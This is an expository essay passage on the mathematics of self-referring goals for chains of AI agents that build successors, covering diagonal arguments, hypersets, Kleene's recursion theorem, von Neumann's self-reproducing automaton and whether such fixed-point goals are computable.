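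We could try to get G* this way by taking the values in Y to be goals, α to be agi, and f(s, t) to be the goal that agent t would assign to agent s. If every admissible way of assigning goals to agents is represented by some agent, then some agent assigns itself a goal that agi leaves unchanged. This would give us G* without requiring a contraction or even a distance. But the assumption is very strong, because it implies that every admissible transformation of goals has a fixed point, not just agi. It also doesn't show that G* is unique.

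### Reflexive domains

Kauffman applies Lawvere's argument to what he calls a reflexive domain, a set D whose members correspond one-to-one with a selected collection of functions from D to D. Each member is thus also a function, and xy means x applied to y. Given a function F in the collection, let G be the function with Gx = F(xx). The proof works only if G is also in the collection, because G is then a member of D and can be applied to itself. This gives GG = F(GG), so GG is a fixed point of F.

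Suppose the members of D are agents and xy is the successor that x builds when it takes y as its model. Then every admissible way of turning one agent into another leaves some agent unchanged. This is more than G* requires, because the successor need only have the same goal, not be the same agent.

The logician Dana Scott showed that reflexive domains exist by constructing them. Higuchi works through a related example in which the points are sets and only continuous functions are allowed. Continuity means roughly that each output item depends on finitely many input items, and that adding to the input never removes anything from the output. Negation violates the second condition, since adding an item to a set removes it from the set's complement. The restriction therefore excludes the kind of function that caused the problem with yes and no.

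### Values between 0 and 1

If values can be any number from 0 to 1, inclusive, allowing only continuous ways of valuing also looks promising. The argument that ruled out yes and no then doesn't apply, because every continuous function from [0,1] to itself has a fixed point. For example, the natural counterpart of negation turns y into 1 − y, which leaves 1/2 unchanged. In general, the function's graph starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so it must meet the diagonal. This is the one-dimensional case of a theorem of L. E. J. Brouwer.

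Scott Garrabrant turned this into an open problem in March 2017, which was republished as *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2018). The problem is whether there is a topological space X (a set with enough structure to say which functions are continuous) and a continuous function from X onto the space of all continuous functions from X to [0,1]. X is a space of agents, each of which observes one other agent and then chooses between two actions. The function maps each agent to its policy, which gives the probability of the first action for each agent it might observe. Garrabrant wants a small change in an agent to make only a small change in its policy, and every continuous policy to belong to some agent.

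A positive answer would also mean that the one-dimensional Brouwer theorem follows from Lawvere's. In *The Ubiquitous Converse Lawvere Problem*, Garrabrant (2017) asks for something stronger, a continuous function from agents to policies that agrees with each other such function on at least one agent. This function must reach every policy because it agrees with each constant function on at least one agent.

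Two variants of the original problem have quick negative answers. If we replace [0,1] with a circle, no such X exists, because rotating a circle is continuous and can move every point. So any construction that would also work for a circle must be wrong. The second variant requires agents and policies to correspond one to one, continuously in both directions. Garrabrant reports an argument by Sam Eisenstat that such a correspondence would let us choose a fixed point for each continuous function from [0,1] to itself so that the choice varied continuously with the function, which is impossible.

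No rule can choose a fixed point for every continuous function so that the choice varies continuously with the function. One counterexample is the function that leaves numbers from 1/4 to 3/4 alone, sends smaller numbers to 1/4 and sends larger numbers to 3/4. If we raise it by a tiny amount, its only fixed point is just above 3/4, and if we lower it by a tiny amount, its only fixed point is just below 1/4. The chosen fixed point therefore has to jump even though the function barely changes.

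David Simmons proved more general negative results, which Alex Mennen wrote up in the comments on Garrabrant's post. In one of them, X is a metric space and every function involved must be uniformly continuous, meaning that the precision needed in the input depends only on the precision wanted in the output. No such X contains an agent for every policy. If the distances between different agents are all above some minimum, every policy is uniformly continuous, and Cantor's argument applies. If not, Simmons constructs a policy that needs more precise input than any agent in X can use. Mennen thinks this version may matter because an agent must have a uniformly continuous policy if it can compute that policy to a given precision with limited resources, whatever it observes.

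A second result needs only ordinary continuity but assumes that X is a locally compact Polish space. These include the line, the plane and ordinary spaces of any finite dimension, so the agents can't just be lists of, say, a million numerical settings that vary freely.

Another commenter, Marcello, suggested that a positive answer would follow from finding a reflexive domain that contains a copy of [0,1] and can be mapped continuously onto that copy while keeping the copy's points fixed. A policy would then be a function from the domain to itself whose values all lie in the copy, so some member of the domain would represent it. However, a known construction of this kind, for ordered sets, uses a different notion of continuity from the usual one on [0,1].

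The preprint *Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem as a Corollary of Lawvere* (McCallum, 2020) claims to prove that no X has the required property. It also claims a positive result for a variant that puts two topologies on the same set of agents, one for the agents that have the policies and a coarser one for the agents they observe. McCallum concedes that this set is perhaps too large to be plausible in practice.

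The negative proof seems to have a gap. It relies on a continuous function from [0,1] to itself that has no fixed point in a restricted set of numbers, which contains anything a program can compute from what is already in it. Such functions exist for a square but not for [0,1]. If some fraction is a fixed point, it is in the set. If no fraction is, then the function's value at every fraction is either higher or lower than that fraction, and a program with access to the function can eventually determine which, so it can compute a fixed point by repeatedly halving the interval. The October 2026 edition of Higuchi's survey reports McCallum's result without reproducing the proof. The problem still seems open for topological spaces in general.

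There is a positive answer of a sort if we change the logic. *The Countable Reals* (Bauer and Hanson, 2024) constructs a mathematical universe without the law of excluded middle, the principle that every statement is either true or false. The universe also lacks the axiom of countable choice, which allows infinitely many choices at once. In it, the natural numbers map onto the infinite sequences of numbers from [0,1]. Agents numbered 0, 1, 2, … could therefore have every policy between them, and Brouwer's theorem does follow from Lawvere's. Cantor's first proof that nobody can list the real numbers fails there, because at each step we must choose between two overlapping cases, and the choice may depend on how we represent a number rather than on the number itself. His diagonal argument needs neither of the missing principles, so it still applies to sequences of Ps and Qs. Therefore, even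 in this universe, no numbered list of agents includes one for every pattern of approval and disapproval.

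## Can a goal that contains itself be written down in finite form?

The equation 10x = 3 + x is a short description of 0.333…, the endless decimal for one third. The decimal contains a copy of itself, because multiplying it by 10 gives 3.333…, which is 3 plus the original number.

The unending nest M(M(M(…))) can also be described briefly, by a drawing of one dot labelled "make an agent with this goal" and an arrow from the dot back to itself. The arrow shows which goal the label means. Following it leads back to the same dot and label every time, so the reading never ends, but the drawing is finite. The goal PQPQPQ…, in which successive agents alternate between working on malaria and measles, needs two dots, each with an arrow to the other.

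If there are finitely many dots and one arrow leaves each, the arrows eventually lead back to a dot we have already visited. Such drawings therefore give only the repeating goals of the previous section. Other finite descriptions can give goals that don't repeat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-wellfounded Set Theory* (2008) has an example with two unknown sequences, x and y. In our letters, x is P followed by x and y interleaved (one letter from each in turn), and y is Q followed by y and x interleaved. Exactly one pair of sequences fits. The sequence x begins PPQPQQPPQQPQ and never settles into a repeating block, so these two definitions can describe an endless line of agents whose work follows no repeating pattern.

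### Sets that contain themselves

Goertzel himself suggested hypersets as a compact description. Standard set theory excludes them by the axiom of foundation, which forbids any endless chain of sets in which each contains the next. A set x that contained itself would start such a chain, because x would contain x, which would contain x, and so on.

The anti-foundation axiom replaces this axiom. Marco Forti and Furio Honsell first studied it in 1983, and Peter Aczel made it influential with a book in 1988. It concerns graphs, which are drawings of dots and arrows. A decoration of a graph assigns a set to every dot, so that the members of each dot's set are exactly the sets assigned to the dots its arrows point to. A dot with no outgoing arrows gets the empty set. The axiom is that every graph has exactly one decoration. A single dot with an arrow to itself therefore gets a set Ω whose only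 member is Ω.

In the equation G = {I, G}, I is a fixed set that stands for an ordinary goal. We draw a dot for G with one arrow to itself and another to a dot for I, and continue the graph below I with I's members. The graph has a decoration, so the equation has a solution. If H = {I, H} as well, then putting either G or H at the first dot decorates the graph. The graph has only one decoration, so G = H.

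We can't prove that G equals H from the usual rule that sets with the same members are equal. Each has only itself as a member, so they have the same members only if they are equal. The anti-foundation axiom makes them equal, but some rival axioms allow many different sets of this kind. Adopting anti-foundation is safe because set theory with the axiom is consistent if standard set theory is. The proof translates every statement about hypersets into one about ordinary graphs, so hypersets are in effect a convenient way of talking about graphs.

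As a model of a goal, {I, G} doesn't record which member the successor should work on and which it should hand down. Similarly, Ω could stand for the goal of making an agent with the same goal or for the goal of destroying every such agent. An ordered pair ⟨I, G⟩, or a label on the dot, removes the ambiguity, and the resulting equations still have exactly one solution.

More importantly, the axiom covers only equations that build a set out of listed parts. For instance, no set equals the set of all its own subsets, because Cantor's theorem still holds. The axiom covers G* = agi(G*, I, C) if agi only wraps a goal in another layer. If agi also changes the goal's contents, say by dropping whatever is too demanding for C, the axiom doesn't guarantee a solution.

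### Goertzel's limit goal

In a 2020 blog post, Goertzel used hypersets to describe a goal that includes its own improvement. The goal G has three parts: achieve A, create an improved goal G_1, and fulfil G_1. His example of A is working towards a world where all sentient beings experience growth, joy and choice. Here the first agent has to work on the ordinary goal itself, which it did not have to do in the mixed form of 2013.

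G_1 must fulfil the spirit of G, written G ⇒ G_1, where the formulation of G includes what "spirit" means. We must also be able to get G_1 by combining G with something else of nonzero complexity, written G_1 > G. G_1 then leads to G_2 in the same way, and so on. The limit goal, G_∞, is to achieve A, to create G_∞ so that G_∞ > G_∞ and G_∞ ⇒ G_∞, and to fulfil G_∞.

G_∞ > G_∞ means that adding something to G_∞ gives G_∞ again. Goertzel answers that this makes sense for infinite objects, though it seems impossible, and gives the example (1, 1, 1, …) = append(1, (1, 1, …)). Adding another 1 to an endless list of 1s leaves it unchanged, just as adding another M leaves the unending nest unchanged, but adding a 2 would change the list. G_∞ therefore stays the same only under additions of the right kind, and an agent that has reached G_∞ "improves" its goal by leaving it as it is.

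To ask whether G, G_1, G_2, … approach G_∞, Goertzel needs a distance between hypersets. He proposes the following construction:

1. Draw each hyperset as a graph with a marked starting dot.
2. Choose a rule that gives every arrow a contraction ratio and a probability. The graph then becomes a recipe for placing shrunken copies of figures inside one another, and the result is a fractal, like the Koch snowflake.
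3. Apply the same rule to both graphs, and record the two fractals to the same finite precision.
4. Find the normalised information distance between the two records. This is roughly the length of the shortest program that turns one record into the other, in the harder direction, divided by the length of the shortest program that produces the more complex record from scratch.
5. Take the least upper bound of these distances over all levels of precision.
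6. Average the result over all the rules, using some reasonable probability distribution.

Program lengths vary between computers, so the distance depends on the choice of reference computer, which Goertzel acknowledges as a drawback. He also says it isn't clear which geometry makes the most sense for hypersets. He says it seems plausible that the goals converge to G_∞ under this distance, but he doesn't prove it. His tentative conclusion that goals change little late in a long series of revisions depends on this convergence.

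There are two reasons to doubt the convergence. Fractals of this kind normally require at least one arrow to leave every dot, but the graph of an ordinary finite set has dots that no arrow leaves, so the finite goals in the series need a further convention. Step 5 is a bigger problem. Suppose the nth fractal differs from the limit only in details smaller than 2^(−n). Their records are identical at coarse precision but differ at fine enough precision, where a program that turns the limit's record into the nth record needs enough information to work out n. Large numbers usually take more information to specify than small ones, so the distance at the worst precision need not shrink as n grows. Measuring how far apart the fractals lie in space would avoid this problem.

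### Programs that use their own text

Programs offer another way to write down a self-referring goal. The logician Stephen Kleene published his recursion theorem in 1938. *Recursion Theorem* (Hadzilacos, 2025) states it for any program T that takes two inputs, the text of a program and a further input x. There is then a program R that, for every x, does whatever T does when given R's own text and x. Programmers can therefore write "let s be my own text" in a program, and there will be an ordinary program with the same effect.

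R can't simply contain a full quotation of itself, because it would then have to be longer than it is. Instead, R consists of three pieces that run in order, A, B and T:

- A prints the text of the program "B, then T".
- B takes any text m and produces the text of the program "print m, then run m".
- T receives what B produces, together with x.

When m is the text of "B, then T", A is the step that prints m, and running m means running B and then T. So B produces the text of "A, then B, then T", which is R. A contains the text of B and T but not its own text, which B reconstructs from what A printed.

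The same trick works in English. Carrying out the following instruction reproduces it. Write this twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write this twice, the second time in quotation marks:". A program that prints its own text is called a quine, after the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) points out that Kleene essentially constructed such a program years before anyone built a computer.

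We can use the theorem to write an agent whose target is a successor with the agent's own goal description. The agent has two parts, GOAL and PLANNER:

```
GOAL, given the design of a possible successor N:
  1  let g be the text of this GOAL part
  2  if the GOAL part of N is not exactly g, answer no
  3  if the PLANNER part of N fails the building test, answer no
  4  otherwise answer yes

PLANNER, given resources C:
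  5  go through the designs that fit within C
  6  build the first one for which GOAL answers yes
```

Lines 2 to 4 play the role of T, with g as the program text and N as the further input. The recursion theorem supplies line 1. The building test is a fixed set of construction problems with a time limit, so line 3 always finishes. N needs the same GOAL part as its maker, but its PLANNER can be completely different and much better. For the mixed form, we would add to GOAL a description of the ordinary goal I and a test of whether N can achieve it.

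This construction doesn't require a distance between goals, so it needs neither contraction nor completeness. But it doesn't give a unique goal. Suppose we add a comment to GOAL, which is ignored when the program runs. Line 1 now returns a slightly longer text, and line 2 accepts only successors that have the comment. The old and new goals fit the same description, but each rejects the other's successors. We can add any number of comments, so there are infinitely many such goals, whereas Banach's theorem gives exactly one.

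### Von Neumann's automaton

By 1948, the mathematician John von Neumann had designed a machine that builds copies of itself. It has a building unit, a copying unit, a control unit and a tape that describes all three. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes how it works. First, the control unit has the copying unit duplicate the tape. Then it has the building unit assemble a new machine from loose parts, following the description. Finally, it attaches the copied tape to the new machine and releases it.

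A description that had to contain a description of itself, and so on, would never end. Von Neumann's machine avoids this by using its tape in two ways. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, explains that the building unit interprets the tape, while the copying unit duplicates it without interpreting it. Similarly, in Kleene's proof, B both quotes m and makes a program that runs it. The machine's description is finite, though not small. In von Neumann's later version on a grid of squares, the machine and its tape would take up about 200,000 squares.

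Von Neumann also wanted machines that could build machines more capable than themselves. If we add a unit D that does some other work, and describe it on the tape, the offspring get D too. A change to the description of D passes to all later generations, while damage to the other three units usually leaves the machine unable to reproduce. Von Neumann thought that machines below a critical size could make only simpler machines, while those above it could make equally or more complicated ones. *Towards a Self-Replicating Turing Machine* (2023) takes up his question of whether this process can also produce more efficient machines, but adds little to his answer.

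Passing on only a goal is easier than copying a whole machine, especially for a large language model. A complete description of such a model would contain all its weights, the numbers it learned in training. *Dalek* (2026), a paper on the design of AI agents, notes that the model can't access these weights while computing its output. But a goal description could be a short file that the agent can read and copy.

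### Same text, same behaviour, same preference

The recursion theorem guarantees that an agent can obtain its own goal text and compare it with its successor's. Whether the two agents have the same goal depends on how "the same goal" is defined.

Yanofsky proves a version of the theorem about behaviour. For every computable function h that turns any program into a program, some program n behaves exactly like h(n), though their texts may differ. For example, if h turns each program in a numbered list of all programs into the next one, then somewhere on the list two neighbours give the same output for every input.

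Let h(n) be the successor that some automatic design procedure would produce from program n. By the theorem, some program n behaves exactly like its own successor, h(n). The successor might be faster, but it can't solve any problem that its maker couldn't solve with more time. This equivalence is too strict for agents that are supposed to become more capable.

G* requires agents to have the same preferences, but not to behave the same way. A weak chess program and a strong one may both prefer a win to a draw and a draw to a loss, but they choose different moves because the strong program is better at finding winning moves.

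In the agent above, matching text gives us part of this. If N runs in the same programming language as its maker, N's GOAL part gives the same answer as its maker's for every design. But N shares the preference only if its PLANNER uses those answers to decide what to build. A successor could contain the right text and never run it, and the building test might not reveal this. Line 2 also rejects some successors it should accept, such as one whose GOAL part has been rewritten to run faster but gives the same answers. We could compare the answers instead of the texts, but no program can do this reliably in every case.

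Self-reference also doesn't make an agent tend to keep its goal. Zhang and colleagues use the recursion theorem to construct a program that simulates itself for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and rewrites its own text. The designer has to supply the evaluation function, which determines whether the new program is better. They also claim to prove that a program in their standard form can reach any program text through a finite series of rewrites, and the rewrites can also change the mechanism that makes them. Such a program has full access to its goal and can replace it with any other.

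### "The goal I now have"

A self-referring goal can be written much more briefly as "make an agent with the goal I now have". The phrase "the goal I now have" is a pointer, which indicates where to find the goal without spelling it out. Its meaning depends on who reads it and when, whereas a quine contains enough text to reconstruct itself.

If an agent copies this sentence word for word into its successor, "I" in the copy means the successor. Similarly, two kings who each want "my son" to rule can use the same words but want different people to rule. The sentence refers to the same goal for the maker and the successor only if they have the same goal, and comparing the two copies won't reveal whether they do.

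In the mixed form, a copying error can change the goal without changing the instruction to pass it on. Suppose one file contains "eradicate malaria" and another contains "pass on the goal in the first file". If an error changes "malaria" to "measles", the second file is still correct word for word, and all later agents pass on the goal of eradicating measles. The first agent would have rejected the faulty successor if the text it compared with the successor's had included the word "malaria".

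The word "now" is also a problem, because it refers to a different time whenever the agent reads it. An agent could build a machine that only plays chess and then change its own goal to playing chess. If it then reread its original instruction, it would find that it had made an agent with the goal it now has. We can prevent this by specifying a time, as in "the goal that the first agent had at noon on 1 May 2030". But then every later agent needs a reliable record of what that goal was, so somebody has to write the goal out after all.

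We may also want a reference to shift when it is copied. A computer might store the one-dot drawing as a label and the memory address that its arrow leads to, say 7041. If we copy this record into another machine, address 7041 there might hold a list of chess openings, and the arrow would lead to those. If the record instead contains the instruction "return to the start of this record", the arrow in the copy leads to the copy's own dot. The original arrow and the copied one lead to different places, but both drawings unfold into the same goal.

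## Is such a goal uncomputable?

A complete space of goals usually has to contain goals without programs, because there are more goals than programs. This doesn't show that a goal like G* has no program, though *Quasi-Mathematical Speculations on Contraction Maps and Hypothetical Friendly Super-AIs* concludes from it that such a goal "can never quite be achieved using ordinary computers, but only approximated". The real numbers also form a complete space, and nearly all of them have no program, but the fixed point of halving a number and adding 1 is 2, which does have one.

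### Three meanings of "uncomputable"

Calling a goal uncomputable could mean that no finite program specifies it, that no program can decide whether an agent has met it, or that no program can achieve it.

*Computable counter-examples to the Brouwer fixed-point theorem* (Potgieter, 2008) gives the usual definition, by which a number is computable if some program, given any n, produces a fraction within 2^(−n) of it. So √2 is computable, although no program ever finishes printing its digits. Similarly, let us say that a program specifies a goal if it can approximate the goal as closely as we ask, even if it never produces the goal exactly.

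The three meanings come apart in simple cases:

- "Write a program that never stops" is a complete specification, and an endless loop achieves it. But no program can decide, for every program we might submit, whether it meets the goal. This is the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved undecidable.
- "Find a fraction whose square is 2" is easy to check, because we only have to square the answer. But no program can achieve it.
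- Let r be an uncomputable number between 1/2 and 1, and let a goal give the score r to outcomes without malaria and 0 to all others. No program specifies this goal, since it would have to compute r. An agent could still achieve it by eradicating malaria, and could check by counting cases.

So even if G* had no program, it might be perfectly achievable.

### A program for G*

Suppose that F(X) = agi(X, C) is a contraction and that we know k. Suppose also that the starting goal G_0, the distance and F are computable. For F, this means that a program can approximate F(X) as closely as we like if it can get close enough approximations to X. The following program then approximates G* to within any error e:

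1. Compute a number D that is at least the distance from G_0 to G_1.
2. Find a number of steps N for which k^N · D/(1 − k) is below e/2. By Banach's error bound, G_N is then within e/2 of G*.
3. Apply F to G_0 N times, precisely enough to get within e/2 of G_N.

With k = 0.5, D = 0.4 and e = 0.001, N is 11. The program is finite and works for every e, so G* is computable, no matter how many uncomputable goals are near it. *Proof mining in metric fixed point theory and ergodic theory* (2009) calls the fixed-point theory of contractions "essentially trivial" even from a computational point of view.

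G* is computable even if we don't know k. Some fraction below 1 is large enough to serve as k, and the program with that fraction written into it is correct, though we don't know which program that is. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) draws a similar distinction for agents that learn a rule from a teacher. Each rule in the paper's main model has a short program with the rule's few coefficients written in, but this doesn't help a learner that doesn't know the coefficients.

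We do need F to be computable. Potgieter's example is a function that moves every point of a square halfway towards a point *a* that has no program. It is a contraction with k = 1/2, and *a* is its only fixed point. The function has no program either, because we could use such a program to compute *a*. In general, if agi has a program and is a contraction on a space with computable goals and a computable distance, then G* has a program too.

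The converse is false. Multiplying by an uncomputable number between 0 and 1 is an uncomputable contraction, but its fixed point is 0.

### Convergence without an error bound

In 1949, Ernst Specker constructed a computable, increasing sequence of fractions whose limit is not computable. According to *Computability and analysis* (2012), this established an earlier claim of Turing's.

We can get such a sequence from the halting problem, using a formula in *Effective weak convergence and tightness of measures in computable Polish spaces* (2024). We number all programs 0, 1, 2, … and run them together, giving each a little time in turn. Whenever program *a* stops, we add 2^(−(a+1)) to a running total. The total never passes 1, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … is 1.

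If we could compute the limit, we could find out whether program 7, say, ever stops. We would wait until the total was less than 2^(−8) below the limit. If program 7 had not stopped by then, it never would, because stopping would add 2^(−8) and take the total past the limit. The same method would work for every program, and that would solve the halting problem.

Specker's sequence has no computable bound on the remaining error. The total might stay the same for a billion steps and then jump by 1/2 when program 0 stops. *Local stability of ergodic averages* (2007) describes the missing property as predictability rather than speed. A contraction with k = 0.99 may converge slowly, but we can calculate a bound on its remaining error at each step.

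In a line of agents, the nth agent's goal could give one outcome the running total after n steps as its score, with all the goals agreeing about everything else. The limit of these goals has no program, even though each goal in the line has one. No computable contraction could produce this line from a computable starting goal.

*A computational study of a class of recursive inequalities* (2022) shows that a sequence may have no computable error bound even when its limit is computable. For example, let the nth term be 1/(a+1) if program *a* stops at step n, and 0 if no program does. The terms approach 0, because each program stops at most once. But if we could compute a step after which all terms were below 1/(a+1), we could find out whether program *a* ever stops by running it until that step, and no algorithm can do this for every program.

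Specker's limit is still limit computable, which means that some program produces an endless series of approximations that converges to it. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) compares such a program to an algorithm that we can interrupt at any time for a preliminary answer, which will be good if the program has run long enough, but we don't know how long that is. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) contrasts approximation to "pre-specified" precision with that to "arbitrary but unknown" precision. Goertzel's "only approximated" could mean either, but only the second would be a real limitation.

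A computable sequence of numbers between 0 and 1 may never settle, but it always keeps returning arbitrarily close to at least one number. *Computability and Analysis, a Historical Approach* (2016) reports Le Roux and Ziegler's result that, for some of these sequences, no such number is even limit computable.

### What agi asks about a successor

If goals are nested descriptions and agi only adds another M to the front, agi is computable. It may not be computable if goals are scores for outcomes, because scoring an outcome with agi(G, C) then requires determining whether a system in that outcome "can adequately figure out how to achieve" G, which depends on the system's behaviour.

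Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about such questions in 1953. If a property depends only on what a program outputs for each input, not on its text or speed, then no program can decide which programs have it, unless every program has it or none does.

To prove this for the ability to work out how to eradicate malaria, let S be a system with that ability. Given any program p, write a new program that first runs p, ignores the result, and then does whatever S does. If p stops, the new program has the same ability as S. If p never stops, the new program never produces anything, so it doesn't have the ability. We could therefore use a reliable test for the ability to determine whether p stops.

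Considering only programs that always answer doesn't remove the difficulty. Lu proves that no program can take any two programs that answer yes or no to every question and return a finite list of questions that is sure to reveal any difference between them. Suppose that one program always answers no, while the other answers yes to question n only if p stops at exactly step n. If the two differ on the list, p stops. If they agree on the list, they agree on everything, so p never stops. Such lists would again solve the halting problem. (If we already know that the two programs differ, we can simply try questions until we find a difference.)

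G* is an output of agi, since G* = agi(G*, C). If agi's scores depend on a question that no program can decide, G*'s scores may too. G* may therefore be uncomputable on this reading, but the reason would be the phrase "can adequately figure out", not the completeness of goal space.

The resource limit C can make such a goal computable. If C allows an hour for each situation and there are finitely many situations, we can run the successor for an hour on each and look at its answers. Rice's theorem doesn't apply, because the test depends on the successor's speed. But a time limit isn't enough if there are infinitely many situations and the time allowed grows from one to the next. For example, suppose the nth situation allows enough time to run p for n steps and then answer. A successor could do this and answer wrongly if p had stopped. All its answers would arrive on time, but they would all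 be right only if p never stopped.

An agent also needs only one successor that it can recognise as good, not a test that works for every possible successor. Similarly, a programmer who wants a program that never stops can write an endless loop without solving the halting problem.

### Fixed points without contraction

If agi is continuous but not a contraction, we might rely on Brouwer's theorem, which guarantees a fixed point for every continuous function from a square or a finite-dimensional cube to itself. Juliusz Schauder's theorem extends this to some infinite-dimensional spaces. Neither theorem gives a general method for finding the fixed point.

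On the numbers from 0 to 1, a computable function always has a computable fixed point. *Connected Choice and the Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem* (2012) points out that in two dimensions, a computable function may have no computable fixed point. A goal that gives each of two outcomes a score between 0 and 1 is a point in a square, so the problem can arise even for very simple goals.

V. P. Orevkov published the first counterexample in 1963, and Potgieter explains how it works. The construction starts from a computable list of intervals that meet only at their endpoints. Together they contain every computable number from 0 to 1, but not every real number in that range. Pairing the intervals gives rectangles that cover every computable point of the square. One can then define a function g, rectangle by rectangle, that sends each computable point to the edge of the square and leaves points already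 on the edge where they are.

Applying g and then turning the square by 90 degrees gives a function that fixes no computable point. Every point ends up on the edge, so any fixed point would have to be there, but g leaves edge points where they are and the turn then moves them. However, Orevkov's function is defined only at computable points and has no continuous extension to the whole square.

G. Baigger removed this limitation in 1985 with a computable function on the whole square. His construction also works in stages, each with a larger region of rectangles. Near the edge of the region, the function moves points towards a target on the square's diagonal, just outside the region. The targets approach an uncomputable point, which the finished function leaves fixed. Every computable point eventually falls well inside the region, where the function moves it and later stages don't change the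 function. By Brouwer's theorem the function must have fixed points, but none is computable. They lie on horizontal and vertical lines that cross the whole square, and none is isolated.

Computability can fail when k reaches 1. *Computational Problems in Metric Fixed Point Theory and their Weihrauch Degrees* (Neumann, 2015) studies functions that never increase distances but need not shrink them. A computable function of this kind always has a computable fixed point on a suitable bounded region of ordinary finite-dimensional space, but it may have no computable fixed point when there are infinitely many dimensions. The infinite-dimensional case matters if a goal assigns independent scores to infinitely many outcomes.

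### Points that barely move

In his 2024 paper on metagoals, Goertzel acknowledges that no general algorithm finds the fixed points that Brouwer's and Schauder's theorems guarantee. He instead uses approximate fixed points, which are points x where F(x) is less than a chosen ε > 0 away from x. To find one, a program evaluates F on a grid and refines the grid until F moves some grid point by less than ε.

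The search can take a great deal of computation. A grid with ten possible scores for each of 20 outcomes has 10^20 points. Goertzel suggests using machine learning to guess which parts of the grid are promising, and then checking the chosen point with F itself. He compares this procedure to a system's search for acceptable changes to itself, and argues that the probabilities of the system's various states will eventually change by less than ε from one period to the next, though he says this is not a strict proof.

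He also says the method guarantees that "we can get arbitrarily close to" a true fixed point, but a point that F barely moves may be far from any fixed point. An example is the earlier function that leaves numbers from 1/4 to 3/4 alone and sends every other number to the nearer end of that range. Adding 0.0001 to its output makes 0.7501 its only fixed point, while subtracting 0.0001 makes 0.2499 the only one. Both versions move 1/2 by only 0.0001, although 1/2 is about 0.25 away from either fixed point.

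A smaller ε would help with these two functions, but no program can choose a small enough ε for every function. Suppose a program could take any continuous function from [0,1] to itself and return a number within 0.2 of a fixed point, and we give it the original function. It can examine the function only to some finite precision before it answers, so it would give the same answer if we had raised or lowered the function by a tiny enough amount. But the fixed points of the raised and lowered functions are more than 0.5 apart, so no answer is within 0.2 of both.

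For a contraction, we can make the conversion if we know k, because a point that moves by ε is at most ε/(1 − k) from the fixed point. That bound can still be large if k is close to 1.

*Brouwer's fixed point theorem with sequentially at most one fixed point* (2011) gives another sufficient condition. Roughly, any two sequences of better and better approximate fixed points must approach each other, in which case they converge to a true fixed point. The function that maps every point from 1/4 to 3/4 to itself violates this condition, and Schauder's theorem doesn't guarantee that the condition holds.

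### Agents that predict one another

Suppose two agents each want to choose the best response to what the other will do. If each tries to predict the other by simulating it, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and so on without end. Leike and colleagues avoid this regress with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs.

We give the oracle a program, an input and a fraction p, and ask whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The program may itself consult the oracle, even about its own behaviour. For example, a program could query the oracle about whether it is more likely than not to output 1, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the definition allows either answer in this case.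 The oracle's answers are a kind of fixed point, because they affect what the programs do, which in turn determines which answers are allowed.

No reflective oracle is computable. If one were, a program could compute the probability that the oracle would answer yes to the question about the program, instead of asking the oracle. It could then output 0 if that probability was above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. Its output would no longer be random, so the oracle would have to give a definite answer, and that answer would be wrong.

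However, Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracle is limit computable. They list all possible questions and search for answers in stages:

1. At stage k, choose probabilities of answering yes to the first k questions, in multiples of 2^(−k).
2. Run the programs in those questions for k steps each, and check that their behaviour so far doesn't contradict the answers.
3. If the answers pass, extend them to one more question with finer probabilities. If no extension passes, go back and change an earlier choice.

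Each stage has only finitely many choices, so the search revises each choice only finitely often, and the answers converge. But as with Specker's sequence, there is no computable bound on when the large changes end.

It follows that any computable environment with several agents has limit-computable policies that are each optimal given the others. Wyeth and colleagues informally describe such an equilibrium as "everyone assumes everyone else is playing a best response to this strategy profile". The description refers to itself, much as G* does, because "this strategy profile" means the strategies being described.

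The policies in a particular game can still be easy to compute. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. At equilibrium, each player shows heads half the time. The oracle is uncomputable because it has to answer questions about every program, but some of the equilibria it can find are computable. Similarly, agi may have no program that works for every goal, even though its fixed point has a short program.

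## Does such a goal ask for anything definite?

Let M again mean "make an agent with this goal", and let p be the goal of eradicating malaria. We can find out what M(M(M(p))) requires by removing one M at a time. After three steps only p is left, and p is about the world. But removing an M from the unending nest M(M(M(…))) leaves the same nest, so we never reach a goal about malaria or anything else we could observe. A short program for the nest doesn't help, because it can only print more Ms.

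One objection to the pure form is that it is empty. A machine has the goal G* if it is trying to make an agent that has G*. But whether that agent would have G* depends on what it would try to make, and so on. Goertzel gave no reason in *Quasi-Mathematical Speculations on Contraction Maps and Hypothetical Friendly Super-AIs* for finding the pure form uninteresting, but emptiness would be a good reason.

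### Sentences about their own truth

The sentence "This sentence is true" has the same problem. We can suppose that it is true or that it is false, and neither leads to a contradiction. Kripke (1975), in *Outline of a Theory of Truth*, calls such sentences ungrounded. To evaluate a sentence about the truth of other sentences, we first have to evaluate those sentences, which may be about the truth of still others. A sentence is grounded if this process ends in sentences that don't mention truth, such as "Snow is white". Kripke's other examples of ungrounded sentences include two that each assert the truth of the other, and an infinite series in which each sentence asserts the truth of the next. The series has the same structure as an endless line of agents.

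Kripke makes the idea precise by building up the meaning of "true" in stages. At first the word is undefined for every sentence. We evaluate the sentences that don't contain it, then the sentences about the truth of those, and so on. Later stages add truth values but never remove any. Eventually, perhaps after infinitely many stages, no more can be added, and "true" applies to exactly the sentences that come out true. This is the smallest fixed point, and the grounded sentences are those that have a truth value in it.

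"This sentence is true" has no truth value in Kripke's minimal fixed point. But if we declare it true at the start, the same construction leads to another fixed point in which it is still true. Declaring it false works equally well, so Kripke concludes that the choice is arbitrary. "This sentence is false", by contrast, has no truth value in any fixed point.

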